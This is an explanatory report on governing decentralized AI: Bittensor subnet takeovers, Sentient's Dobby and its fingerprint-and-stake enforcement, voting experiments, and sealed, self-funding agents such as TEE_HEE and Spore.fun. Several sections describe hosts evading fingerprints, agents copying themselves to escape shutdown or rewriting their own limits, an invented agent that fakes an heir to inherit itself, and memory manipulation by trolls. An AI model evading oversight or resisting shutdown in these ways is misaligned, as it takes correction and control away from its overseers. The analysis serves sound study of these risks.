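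Dare also kept the owner's key to subnet 3, but this didn't let him preserve its scoring rule. On 13 April, four days after the announcement, Steeves relaunched the subnet as Teutonic, as TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) describes. Miners had been improving one shared model together. Under the new rule, each submits a rival model, which validators test on 10,000 text samples. The miner whose model predicts the samples best receives all the subnet's rewards until another model beats it. Miners can use any hardware and any training method.

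Validators were evidently willing to run this rule while somebody else held the owner's key, which should reassure anyone who worries that a departing owner could hold a subnet hostage. But Steeves also replaced the value specification of one of the network's most valuable subnets in four days, without a vote. Dare's broader complaint was about that kind of influence, which doesn't depend on the Triumvirate. Steeves still advised people not to buy the subnet's token, because Dare might be able to drain money from its pool.

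### A rule for taking over a subnet

On the evening Covenant left, Steeves wrote that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership". The rule took effect in July 2026. Holders lock a subnet's tokens in support of a key, and the lock gradually accumulates a score called conviction. Under the original version, the key with the most conviction became the subnet's owner once the subnet was more than a year old and the total conviction of all lockers exceeded 10 percent of its outstanding tokens.

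In a perpetual lock, which keeps the tokens locked until the holder changes its type, conviction after *t* days is

conviction = locked tokens × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/43))

Tokens locked in support of the current owner's key count in full immediately. Other locked tokens count for 63 percent of their amount after 43 days and 86 percent after 86 days, and never quite reach 100 percent.

Suppose a subnet is 14 months old and has 3 million tokens outstanding. The owner has locked 250,000, and a challenger puts 400,000 into a perpetual lock. Their combined total must exceed 300,000 for ownership to change. It passes that threshold on the sixth day, when the challenger has earned only about 52,000, because the owner's 250,000 count towards it. The challenger overtakes the owner after about 42 days, when 400,000 × (1 − *e*^(−42.2/43)) reaches 250,000, and becomes the new owner. The total is then about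 500,000, or nearly 17 percent of the tokens outstanding.

An owner who noticed in time could stop this by locking another 150,000 tokens, since the challenger's conviction would never quite reach 400,000.

The original rule lasted only a few weeks. In early August an upgrade stopped counting tokens that the protocol owned or had destroyed, which lowered the threshold and accidentally made takeovers cheaper. Another upgrade went live on 14 August, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026). Since then, a single key has needed conviction above 18 percent of the remaining "eligible" tokens, and the owner's lock no longer helps the challenger.

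If all 3 million tokens in the example were eligible, the threshold would now be 540,000. The challenger with 400,000 would never reach it. A lock of 600,000 would reach it in 99 days, and one of 800,000 in about 48.

Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates the cost of buying enough tokens to take over each of the 88 subnets that were more than a year old.

| Rule | Median cost | Subnets under 1,000 TAO | Subnets where one purchase could not supply enough tokens |
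|---|---|---|---|
| July: 10 percent of outstanding tokens, all locks counted | 2,182 TAO | 13 | 2 |
| Early August: 10 percent of eligible tokens, all locks counted | 1,765 TAO | 23 | 1 |
| From 14 August: 18 percent of eligible tokens, one key alone | 3,915 TAO | 5 | 21 |

At early May prices, 3,915 TAO was worth about $1.1 million. The challenger's real cost would be different, because they would still own the tokens afterwards but could not sell them quickly. If they switched to a lock that releases tokens over time, 37 percent would still be locked after about 130 days.

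According to TAO Daily, Steeves cited this delay when community members asked him about a rich saboteur. He said everyone else could sell while the attacker's tokens were locked, leaving the attacker with devalued tokens. *Conviction Will Be Quiet*, by the subnet operator Manifold Labs, argued that most challenges weren't worth trying even under the easier July rule. A challenger would have to buy a large stake at high prices and then give the owner about two months' warning.

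Neither argument would do much to deter a surveillance contractor who thought lifting a ban was worth $1 million in falling tokens.

Steeves also pointed out that validators could refuse to follow a hostile new owner, who would then have a key but no working scoring rule. This is the stronger defence, and the relaunch of subnet 3 suggests that validators can disregard the owner. But it depends on who the validators are. Locked tokens can stay staked with a validator, so a challenger with over 18 percent of the tokens would probably also have some influence over the scoring.

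In mid-August, no challenger was ahead of the owner in any of the 88 subnets. Bittensor's announcement doesn't mention any completed takeovers, and none seems to have been reported since.

### What an owner can change

A successful challenger receives the owner's share of new tokens and can adjust the subnet's settings. The October 2026 upgrade also lets owners choose once a week how to divide the new tokens. They can take up to 33 percent for themselves and give validators up to 50 percent, but miners must get at least 33 percent. The new owner of a subnet with a surveillance ban could publish a scoring rule without the ban and, in the same week, raise their own share from 18 to 33 percent.

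The owner can't make validators run that rule, and can't change the protocol or recall weights that miners have already published. The network also limits how often owners can change each setting, though the Triumvirate can alter those limits, as TAO Daily's *Exploring the Latest Bittensor Upgrade* explains.

A new subnet owner doesn't have to keep their tokens locked to stay in charge. According to Bittensor's *Conviction locks*, ownership changes only if another key leads and exceeds 18 percent by itself. The new owner could start releasing tokens and lock more if a challenger appeared, since an owner's locks count at once. Unlike an attacker who must keep paying for a majority of votes, the new owner mostly has to watch for challengers and keep tokens available to lock.

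The holder of a subnet's owner key may not be the one who runs the subnet. In November 2026 Astrid Intelligence's *Subnet 127 update* announced that another firm, Zils, would operate that subnet while Astrid kept the owner's key. Anyone trying to find out who sets the values there would have to check the two companies' agreement as well as the blockchain.

An investor can also avoid the contest by buying a subnet privately from its owner, which Gaspar notes can cost less than registering a new one. A buyer who gets the key this way doesn't have to lock 18 percent of the tokens, and the other holders don't get weeks of public warning before the subnet changes hands.

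## Experiments in letting a community set a model's values

Bittensor has no procedure for asking its token holders what values a model should have. Two other projects have tried to let a community decide. Sentient retrained a model, Dobby, but has apparently never held a vote on the model's values. Academic researchers built a voting platform, Inclusive.AI, and held votes on how AI should behave, but no developer had to act on the results.

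### What Sentient means by loyalty

Oh and colleagues call an AI loyal to a community if the community owns, aligns and controls it. Ownership means people can use the model only with the community's approval, and members share the income. Alignment means the model's values match the members' consensus. Control means members can build in functions that work the same way every time. They give AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, as an example of alignment and control together. One part, trained on mathematicians' ordinary writing, suggests proofs, and another checks every step in a formal language.

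On Dobby's model page, Sentient defines loyalty differently, as allegiance to freedom and crypto "even under immense duress". The two definitions conflict if members change their minds about crypto. If most of them turned against it after a crash, a Dobby that kept praising it would still meet the model page's definition but would no longer be loyal to the members.

Oh and colleagues plan to weight members' opinions by stake so that extra influence costs money. Anyone can open many accounts on a permissionless network, and if every account counted equally, one person with 10,000 accounts could outvote everybody else.

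Weighting by stake also gives the most influence to those with the most money. Suppose 1,000 members give their opinions on surveillance, and ten of them have committed 20,000 tokens each while the other 990 have committed 100 each. The ten then account for 67 percent of the result, even if all the others disagree with them. Oh and colleagues complain that a few companies now choose AI's values without asking what humanity thinks. Weighting by stake would consult more people, but it wouldn't survey humanity either.

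### How Sentient made Dobby

In January 2025, Sentient released two small preview versions of Dobby, one ruder than the other. On the page for the milder one, *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B*, Sentient promised that users' feedback would steer the development of a 70-billion-parameter model, which it released in February.

The data from Sentient's small campaign included material about cryptocurrency, libertarian thought and Sentient's own white paper, along with general exercises and safety examples. Support for freedom and cryptocurrency may well have been the participants' real consensus. But people who dislike cryptocurrency were unlikely to join a crypto organisation's campaign, so their absence is weak evidence of wider agreement.

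The retraining worked, at least by Sentient's own measures. On an internal test called Freedom Bench, Dobby kept its opinions under pressure much better than the original Llama. Its general abilities barely changed, except that its instruction-following score fell from 93 to 85 percent.

Oh and colleagues call retraining a community's model to hold somebody else's values a "fine-tuning attack". Sentient made Dobby by doing technically the same thing to Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence allowed it. Dobby is therefore good evidence of how easily somebody could undo Sentient's changes by retraining the model again.

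Over 650,000 people reportedly claimed the part-ownership certificates that Sentient offered. That is a very large number for an AI governance experiment, but it doesn't show how many of those people helped decide anything.

### A deposit that depends on the model's values

Oh and colleagues illustrate their scheme of locked stakes and fingerprints with a model whose community supports free speech. A host that has signed the agreement retrains the model to refuse political questions and offers it as a public chatbot. Before the host loses its stake, testers have to show that the chatbot runs the community's model, by getting enough matching answers to the secret questions. They then have to show that the chatbot no longer follows the community's values.

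A good fingerprint has to look like a normal question but have an answer that other models rarely give. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentient's method. The researchers start with an ordinary phrase and have the model rank the words that might come next. They exclude the most likely words, which together have an 80 percent chance of coming next, and pick at random from the three ranked just below them. They then train the model to give the resulting answer, which is sensible but unusual.

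Because these answers are only slightly odd, learning them does little damage to the rest of the model. The team added 24,576 fingerprints to an 8-billion-parameter Llama without making it noticeably worse. Oh and colleagues report that about 4,000 fingerprints remained after later fine-tuning, compared with fewer than 100 under an older method that paired English phrases at random.

One matching answer proves little, since an unrelated model might give it by chance. If testers ask *M* questions and accuse the host when more than *m* answers match, the chance of accusing an innocent host is at most

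*e*^(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/3)²)

The formula uses *M*/3 because an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving each secret answer, though in practice the chance is usually far lower. With 20 questions and more than 15 matches, the risk of a false accusation is at most about one in 1,000. But if the host's retraining has erased half of the fingerprints, testers can expect only about half of the answers to match, and under the same formula they would need about 125 questions for equally strong proof.

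Testers can safely use each question only once, because the host may recognise it and block it. If each check uses 125 questions, 24,576 fingerprints would last for about 200 checks. Oh and colleagues have also tested reusable fingerprints, in which the right answer depends on a hidden rule, such as whether the question has more words from one secret list than from another.

Sharing the fingerprints among the owners, as Sentient intends, makes them harder to keep secret. Even with 24,576 fingerprints, there would be only one for every 26 of Dobby's 650,000 owners. A dishonest host could also become an owner and learn some of the questions before the testers asked them.

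### Hosts that hide the fingerprints

The 4,000 remaining fingerprints had survived only ordinary retraining, not efforts by a host to avoid detection. Oh and colleagues expected such efforts to be difficult because the host wouldn't know which questions to remove.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues, including Oh and Viswanath, soon found that a host can evade fingerprinting without knowing the secret questions. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), they tested ten designs against a host that has the model's weights and understands the general method. The host evaded every fingerprint question for eight of the designs, including Sentient's, and 94 and 65 percent of the questions for the other two. Ordinary users still got useful answers.

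*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) notes that retraining a model, merging it with others or changing its system prompt can weaken many existing fingerprints. It proposes a fingerprint that recovers an identity from the model's answers to ordinary questions. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a recognisable pattern into the way a model discusses a whole subject. This method identified the model in all 57 tests, which covered three models and included deliberate attempts to remove the pattern.

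That is a much better result, but the method's designers chose which attacks to test, as the developers of tamper-resistant models usually did. The method also correctly detected no fingerprints in three models that had none, but three tests are too few to rule out false positives. A method that wrongly flagged one honest host in five would still pass all three tests about half the time.

### What the threat of losing a stake can deter

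A host that cares only about money will keep the agreement if

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that testers prove a breach, *S* is the stake and *G* is what the host gains by breaking the agreement. With a stake of $100,000 and a 30 percent chance of proof, the scheme deters breaches worth less than $30,000.

That 30 percent chance of proof is the product of three assumed chances: 80 percent that testers check the host, 75 percent that they can then identify the model, and 50 percent that they convince whoever judges the case. If the host learns to hide the fingerprints and the chance of identification falls to 5 percent, the chance of proof falls to 2 percent, and the same stake deters only gains below $2,000.

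Sentient could restore the original protection by raising the stake to $1.5 million. At 5 percent annual interest, an honest host would forgo $75,000 a year by locking up that much. A large company might accept this, but most small hosts would probably choose another model, and the network would become less permissionless.

The hardest of these chances to estimate is that the judges will agree a host has broken the model's values, because they have no record like the one Sentient uses to detect unpaid use. Under Sentient's payment scheme, the host must obtain a signed permission from Sentient's platform for every question it sends to the model, so an answer that matches a fingerprint but has no permission is evidence of unpaid use.

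One of Sentient's own examples shows how such a case could be disputed. A student asks Dobby for help with an essay criticising freedom of religion. Dobby refuses and offers a thesis in favour of it, which Sentient presents as loyalty to freedom. If a host retrained Dobby to help with the essay, the testers could call this a breach because the model would be helping to argue against a freedom. The host could reply that helping respects the student's freedom to argue whatever they like. Whoever settled the dispute would also decide what happens to the host's $100,000.

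Oh and colleagues propose that members first write down the community's values clearly enough for people and models to interpret. During training, another language model would then score how well answers fit those values. The same kind of judge could assess hosts, but anyone who controlled its instructions could change what counts as a breach without changing Dobby. A stakeholder vote would be no safer, because a group with most of the tokens could take an innocent rival's stake.

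The agreement also binds only the hosts that signed it. If Sentient gave each host a copy with different fingerprints, testers might trace a leaked copy to its host. Several hosts could try to hide the source by comparing their copies, and the defence that Nasery and Hayase's team proposes against this requires many fingerprints. Even if tracing works and the leaker pays, other people can still run the leaked copy without a stake to lose.

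*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), the paper on which Sentient's plan builds, also treats a stake as insufficient for loyalty. It argues that penalties after the event can protect a developer's income, but that loyalty requires a technical barrier that prevents forbidden outputs. This makes sense, because a host can make up a missed payment later, but nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon once a model has given them out.

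Their ideal is a model that anyone can download but that works well only with a coded permission for each question. The permission has to be part of the calculations that produce good answers, because anyone with the weights and the program could delete a separate password check. They prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted questions, who could learn to copy the model from its answers. They expect a full practical version to take years of research.

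If it worked, it would stop a hostile host from changing the model's values, but it would also give great power to whoever issued the permissions. Suppose token holders controlled the key and a surveillance contractor bought a majority of the tokens. The contractor could refuse permission to everyone who wanted to keep using the version with the ban. They would still have a copy of the old weights but couldn't use it properly, so they would lose the protection that forking normally gives dissenters.

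### Inclusive.AI: testing the votes themselves

Sentient's work focuses on enforcing a community's decision, while the Inclusive.AI experiments tested how voting rules affect the decision and what voters think of it.

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people for *Inclusive.AI* who had visual impairments or came from the Global South, two groups that AI developers often overlook. About half lived in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and the rest in the United States. Participants looked at a picture that the image generator DALL·E had made for the request "A nurse is helping a CEO", and discussed stereotypes with a chatbot and then with one another. They then voted on how the generator should handle such requests. They could keep the current model, let it use more information about the user, let it track and apply the user's preferences, or have users add specific tags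 to their requests.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups in a two-by-two design. Two groups used ranked voting, in which people spread their tokens over the options and each token counts as one vote. The other two used quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens, so 4 tokens give 2 votes and 9 tokens give 3. Under each method, one group received equal numbers of tokens. In the other, 20 percent of participants, like early investors in a network, received 80 percent of the tokens.

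Suppose two voters have 400 tokens each and eight have 25 each. If each token is one vote, the two have 800 of the 1,000 votes. Under quadratic voting, the two have 20 votes each and the eight have 5 each, so each group has 40 votes. Quadratic voting balances the groups this way only if nobody can open extra accounts. If the two rich voters each divided their tokens equally among 16 accounts, they would have 160 of the 200 votes, or 80 percent again. Sharma's team could prevent this because it recruited the participants, but a permissionless network can't easily do so.

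Among the first 102 participants, the voting method affected how people spread their tokens (*p* = 0.022, meaning a difference this large would appear about 2 percent of the time if the method had no effect). Under quadratic voting, people gave about 11 percentage points less to the option of using more information about the user. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for voting method and token distribution to influence each other. Distributing tokens unequally made no detectable difference in this group. It may have mattered more among blind participants, but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.08).

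In all four groups, these 102 participants on average gave the most tokens to letting the model track and apply users' preferences. But Sharma and colleagues report that, across the experiment as a whole, different voting rules produced different winners. The choice of voting rule can therefore matter even when people's opinions are similar.

Token distribution had clearer effects on what people thought of the process. With equal tokens, they rated it almost a full point less likely, on a five-point scale, that the distribution of power could lead to unexpected outcomes. They rated quadratic voting 0.39 points fairer than ranked voting, but slightly lower for participation and civil liberties. Some of the smaller differences could easily be chance. The researchers compared 23 ratings, so for each factor about one would pass the usual 5 percent test even if the factor had no effect. People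 rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic combination.

Sharma, Potter and colleagues used a similar design in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), paying 114 Americans $30 each to take part. Participants discussed an AI model's summary of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, then had 48 hours to vote on improvements. In every group, the most popular choice was to provide more specific facts, which received 33 to 43 percent of the average participant's tokens. Distributing tokens unequally narrowed the gap between the less popular choices but didn't change the favourite.

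Equal tokens also raised the rating for political equality by 0.81 points. But participants rated the voting process highest, at an average of 4.17 out of 5, in the group that combined quadratic voting with unequal tokens. The other three groups averaged between 3.89 and 3.96. People can evidently be happy with a vote in which a few of them hold most of the power.

Before the vote, the researchers also interviewed ten journalists and media specialists about the debate. These experts thought an AI summary should convey the debate's emotion and tell a story, while the public cared more about facts and neutrality. The choice of whom to ask may therefore matter at least as much as the voting method.

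### What the trials leave out

Nobody in these experiments had a reason to buy votes, because the tokens had no market value and participants gained nothing if a particular option won. In the image study, Sharma and colleagues concede that a black market in votes is very hard to suppress under quadratic voting. They point out that organisers could forbid such trades if language models simulated the voters. That would stop the trades but give the power to whoever chose and instructed the simulated voters.

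A simple calculation suggests how much a buyer could have changed. It assumes a group of 30 people in which six hold 80 percent of the tokens and everyone puts all their tokens on one option. If each token counts once, a buyer who wins over four of the six has a majority. Under quadratic voting, the buyer needs all six and one other person. If everyone holds the same number of tokens, the buyer needs 16 people under either method.

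Equal token holdings protect a vote better than quadratic counting does. But holdings don't stay equal for long when people can trade tokens, and buying votes has cost very little in some real DAOs. Keeping holdings equal would require forbidding trading and checking that each person has only one account, so somebody would have to decide who may join.

The participants also had little to lose. They didn't have to pay for retraining, live with the result or decide whether to leave with a copy of the model. Some doubted that developers would carry out their decisions, and Sharma and colleagues suggest government guidelines and audits to make sure they do. The experiments are decent evidence that ordinary people can discuss an AI's behaviour sensibly and express a preference, but they provide little evidence of whether that preference would survive a determined opponent.

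### Whether the owners have changed Dobby

Dobby's owners do not appear to have amended its values. In March 2026 the Sentient Foundation listed nine model files on Hugging Face, all versions of Dobby and none updated since June 2025. In June 2026 Dobby's Sentient Foundation page still presented "preview models for the upcoming family of Dobby LLMs".

The only later revision is a small model, *Dobby-Mini-Unhinged-Plus-Llama-3.1-8B*, which Sentient's model page describes as an improvement based on users' feedback. Its formatting score rose from 0.35 to 0.95, it handled long conversations better, and its tone became slightly more "unhinged". Its stance on freedom and cryptocurrency stayed the same, and the page mentions no vote. Users influenced the model as customers influence any company's product, by giving feedback and leaving the developer to decide what to change.

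Sentient has since introduced a governance token, SENT. According to CoinDesk, people who stake it can vote in the Sentient DAO on matters such as token creation, treasury spending and protocol upgrades. CoinDesk's examples don't include a model's values, although a protocol upgrade could presumably change how Sentient collects those values.

SENT could also influence values indirectly, through staking, which the South Korean exchange Coinone describes as a form of "value alignment" in its disclosure about the token. Holders can stake SENT on particular models and other products, including Dobby. The models and products with more stake receive more new tokens, adjusted for use and revenue. Someone who dislikes Dobby's values might therefore find it easier to fund a rival model than to amend Dobby.

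If Sentient does weight opinions by SENT, the values that count will be those of whoever holds and stakes the token at the time, not necessarily those of the 650,000 people who claimed ownership of Dobby or the people who supplied its training data. Own Your Mind reports that about 66 percent of the supply is reserved for the community, but recipients can sell their tokens. When the site rated the project in spring 2026, the whole supply was worth $731 million. If holders voted with 5 percent of all tokens, the average that Feichtinger and colleagues found in other DAOs, a buyer could match their votes with about $37 million worth of tokens, ignoring the price rise the purchase would cause.

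People who use Dobby without staking SENT would have no weight, and nor would most of the people a surveillance model might watch.

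## Design proposals and early trials: agents that nobody can amend

Some developers have tried to build AIs that nobody can amend, because token holders can sell their votes, council members can be tricked, and a foundation's keyholders can change their minds. They put the AI's rules in a program that has no function for changing them, and run the AI inside hardware that even the machine's owner can't open. Parts of this design have run in public since 2024, but others are still proposals, and some of the writing about those proposals is presented as fiction.

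### Contracts without an upgrade function

Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Sovereign Agents* that nobody, including the original developer, can change or end a smart contract on their own unless its design allows it. The best-known example is Tornado Cash, the payment-hiding service whose token vote an attacker captured in 2023. Its payment-mixing contracts kept working after a court sentenced one of its founders in 2024 to more than five years in prison for money laundering. According to Hu and Rong (2026) in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, government sanctions still cut the service's business sharply because the companies between the service and its users obeyed them.

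An AI network could use a smart contract that nobody can amend to fix the hash of its official weights or cap what an AI agent may spend, and no later majority could change either. But the network can't realistically run a large model inside the contract. Every computer that maintains a blockchain like Ethereum repeats each step of a contract, which is practical for a payment but not for a model with 70 billion parameters. The model has to run on somebody's server, and the contract alone can't check what that server is running.

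A contract also preserves whatever its developers put into it. Lui and colleagues note that an unchangeable record helps auditors but doesn't by itself prevent poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model through bad data. If someone poisons a model before its hash goes into the contract, the contract preserves the poisoned version.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so even an administrator can't read or alter the program. The program can create private keys that never leave the sealed area, which gives it sole control of a cryptocurrency account. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed certificate that contains a hash of the program. Anyone can compile the published source code and check that the hashes match.

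A chatbot called TEE_HEE tested this on the social network X. The people behind earlier bots held the passwords, so nobody could rule out a human author. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how TEE_HEE's developers gave up their access:

1. They gave the sealed program the password to an email account with no recovery options, and the program replaced it with a password of its own.
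2. The program logged in to X, changed that password too, and removed every linked phone number, app and open session.
3. It then obtained a certificate containing the name of the X account, as evidence that it had taken sole control.

Sealed hardware could prevent a host in an AI network from secretly replacing the system prompt, which is one of the easiest ways to amend a model's values. Users could check the hardware's certificate before asking a question, which is a more direct test than Sentient's secret fingerprints. But hosts would have to volunteer for this. A host that had trained out the surveillance ban could decline to provide a certificate, and most users would probably never ask for one.

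TEE_HEE also had gaps, which its developers acknowledged. The language model ran outside the sealed area, and the developers trusted OpenRouter to supply the right one. They could stop the agent by unplugging a single machine. After seven days the program released its passwords so a person could recover the account. The gap left by running the model outside the sealed area is the easiest to close, because some newer graphics processors have sealed areas that can run a model.

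A certificate identifies a program but doesn't show how the program will behave, so testing is still needed to find out whether a sealed model refuses to track somebody across a city.

### Agents that pay for themselves

A sealed agent stops if nobody pays for its server. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider what would happen if the agent earned the money itself. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs, and that plans and acts without continuing human involvement. They expect developers to reach it in four stages:

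1. The agent uses tools, but a sponsor pays its bills and can switch it off.
2. It earns at least as much as it costs to run.
3. It copies itself to new machines, so that shutting down one copy doesn't end it.
4. It also rewrites its own strategies and code when conditions change.

The second stage begins when

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

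Qu and colleagues mention one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent with that income that ran the model continuously would spend about $168 a week on it and have about $32 left for everything else. At the third stage, the agent has to start new copies faster than people shut them down.

In April 2026 they wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, partly because agents were bad at paid work. They cited a 2025 success rate of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. They expected this to delay self-funding agents but not to rule them out, because an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, and models and servers are getting cheaper. An agent that relied on a model with private weights would also need continued permission from the company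 that runs the model.

To make the risks easier to analyse, Qu and colleagues assume that the agent keeps the goals its developer gave it and changes only its methods. This assumption matters a great deal because if an agent at the fourth stage can rewrite its own surveillance ban, it can still amend its values, even if nobody else can.

Even an agent that never rewrites its goals needs income to keep running. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for harmless work may drift into illegal work because it pays better. A surveillance contractor might be able to influence what the agent does by becoming its largest customer, without buying any votes.

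Agents can also escape control without becoming self-sovereign. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* draws this distinction about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents went rogue but didn't copy their weights or try to obtain other computers to run on. The essay predicts that agents will eventually do both.

### What happened in Spore.fun

Spore.fun, the fullest public trial, began in December 2024 and used real money. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed computing, built it as a contest among AI agents, with the rule that only an AI may create an AI. Earlier work was more limited. For example, *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a self-copying contract that ran on a test network in 2022.

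Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the experiment through posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its core developers. Each agent launched its own joke currency and promoted it on X, and the proceeds were meant to pay for its sealed computing. If the currency's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the currency didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

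The original agent had two offspring, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By May 2025 only the original was still running. Its currency was worth $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000.

The developers twice changed how later generations launched, because automated traders were buying up each new currency the moment it appeared, which ruined the new agent's chances. They could also end any agent at will with what Hu and Rong call a "kill switch". X could cut the agents off too, by suspending their accounts or tightening its limits on automated posting.

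Hu and Rong nevertheless state in their two later papers, *Sovereign Agents* and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, that even the original developers can't terminate Spore.fun's agents. The case study is better evidence on this point because it draws on interviews with the people who ran the system. The developers may have removed the switch afterwards, but the experiment could be stopped when Hu and Rong observed it.

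It also revealed a way to change an agent's behaviour that bypasses both the hardware and the developers. The agents stored what people said to them and used it in later posts. The original agent wrote 16,268 replies in about four months, so it took in many other people's words. Trolls found they could get an agent to use an insult by repeating it.

Adam and Eve had identical code but diverged within about two weeks. When a developer suggested letting the community add traits to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the two agents' memories, not to any intention. A comparison of two agents can't rule out chance, since language models' answers vary randomly. Still, if conversation can change an agent's outlook, sealing its code does not keep its values from changing. A developer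 could seal the memory too, but the agent would then learn nothing from its users.

According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent agent's currency voted on the character and purpose of its offspring. Someone who couldn't change a living agent could therefore still try to control its descendants by buying its currency.

### Who can still change or stop a sealed agent

| Who | What they could do |
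|---|---|
| The chip maker | Vouch for a false certificate, or stop vouching for the chip |
| The supplier of the model | Substitute or withdraw the model, if it runs outside the sealed area |
| The seller of computing power | Switch off the machine, but not read or alter the program |
| Whoever funds the agent | Stop paying, if the agent doesn't earn enough by itself |
| The people who run the blockchain | Change its rules, as Ethereum's did after the theft from The DAO |
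| Websites and exchanges | Suspend the agent's accounts or refuse to trade its currency |
| People who talk to it | Influence its behaviour through its memory |

Chip makers may be the hardest of these to do without. *Sovereign Agents* states that they can't remotely access their own sealed chips. But TEE_HEE's certificates were convincing only because they were backed by Intel's signature. If Intel, or a government that could compel it, signed a certificate for a program that wasn't in a genuine sealed area, outsiders would have little way to tell.

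Funding gives only limited control over an agent that nobody can amend. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, observe that such an agent can go bankrupt but can't die, since anyone can revive it years later by adding money. Companies that issue dollar-linked currencies could freeze its savings, but the agent could hold ether instead.

Most of the people listed in the table can stop an agent more easily than they can rewrite it. That suits a community that mainly fears a hostile amendment, because a stopped agent can't help with surveillance. But a buyer who can't change the agent may be able to shut it down and offer its users a different one.

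### When the owner dies

Two speculative design projects from August 2026 depict agents that continue after the people responsible for them are gone. Speculative design uses invented objects to explore a possible future, so these projects are evidence about the problem but not about what works.

Hu and Fangting's fictional technical standard, dated 2035, requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. If no heir comes forward, the community votes to choose a new owner. The standard is a response to drift, the gradual change in an agent's behaviour as developers replace its model and its memories accumulate. A dead owner can't notice or correct this change.

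They then looked for flaws in their own rule. A thief could use a false death certificate to take over a living person's agent. An heir who stands to receive a valuable agent has a motive to murder its owner. In their last scenario, the agent hires people to pass identity checks for an invented human, registers that human as its heir, and so inherits itself. They also concede that compliance would be voluntary, because a developer on a permissionless network can release an agent that ignores the standard.

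In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) take the opposite approach and design an agent to carry out a dead person's wishes indefinitely. The owner can revise the will while alive and rehearse it in simulated situations. After the owner dies, nobody can change the will, though the agent may move to newer models. Only a method the owner chose in advance, such as a court ruling, a community vote or the signatures of several descendants, can end the agent. People have drafted wills on the project's website, but the project has never activated one.

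### Protection from buyers and protection from correction

The argument for a complete lock is strongest when it protects people who can't defend themselves by voting, such as those a model could be used to surveil. With a lock, they don't have to notice an attack or outbid anyone for votes. It also removes the reason to buy votes to lift a ban on surveillance, because even a majority couldn't lift it.

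Hu and Long argue against agents that nobody can amend with the example of Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, which is why people can read *The Trial*. An agent that followed its instructions faithfully would have burned them. English common law similarly limited how long a trust could last, because judges feared that the dead would govern the living forever. A person who carries out instructions can notice that circumstances have changed, and a court can overrule instructions that have become harmful, but both safeguards are lost when nobody can amend the agent.

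Both dangers are real, and how they compare depends on what the network locks. Suppose that over ten years a network has a 10 percent chance of being taken over by a hostile buyer and a 40 percent chance of discovering a serious mistake in its charter. If the two would be equally harmful, and the network would always correct the mistake without a lock, then locking the whole charter would be expected to do four times as much harm as good.

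For a single narrow rule, such as a refusal to help make nerve gas, the chance of regretting a lock might be 1 percent, so locking it would be well worthwhile. A surveillance ban is somewhere in between, because the people who write it can't foresee every search for a missing child or every new kind of camera.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that the economic value of agents that make payments comes from the range of actions people can safely delegate to them, and rejects the aim of maximum independence. On this view, an agent should have limits, keep records and remain answerable to somebody. That is sensible for a bank, which has a regulator and a legal department, but a permissionless network has to decide whom its agents answer to, and whoever it chooses becomes a target for capture.

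### Designs between a lock and a vote

A network could allow amendments but make them slow. The delays that DAOs use against theft last days, but a change to an AI's values might wait a year. A sealed agent could also have a lock that expires, as TEE_HEE's did after a week. A delay gives users time to object or leave, and anyone who buys control has to keep it until the change can take effect. But it also holds up urgent corrections. When an update made GPT-4o encourage self-harm in 2025, a compulsory one-year wait would have delayed the fix by a year.

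Another design would allow only amendments that tighten the limits. Software can enforce this for numbers. A contract could, for example, accept a lower spending cap and reject a higher one. The design works much less well for values, because a new rule against criticising the government would also count as tightening. The censorship that Perplexity removed from DeepSeek's R1 consisted partly of extra refusals. An attacker could add refusals until the model was useless, and nobody could remove them. The design is therefore safest for limits on money, access and permissions, where "tighter" has a clear meaning.

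A third design, used in Hu and Long's methods for ending an agent, lets a guardian stop the agent but not rewrite it. A contractor who bribed the guardian could shut the agent down but couldn't make it help with surveillance, so the bribe would gain the contractor much less than capturing a vote would. If the agent turned out to have harmful values, the guardian could at least end the harm.

The power to shut down an agent is still valuable to an attacker. A rival might pay to have a competitor removed, and a corrupt guardian could demand money to leave the agent running. An honest guardian might hesitate to turn off an agent that a hospital depended on, even if that were the only remedy for a small mistake. The guardian design protects the old agent from amendment, but after a shutdown, the same voters or developers as before choose the values of its replacement.

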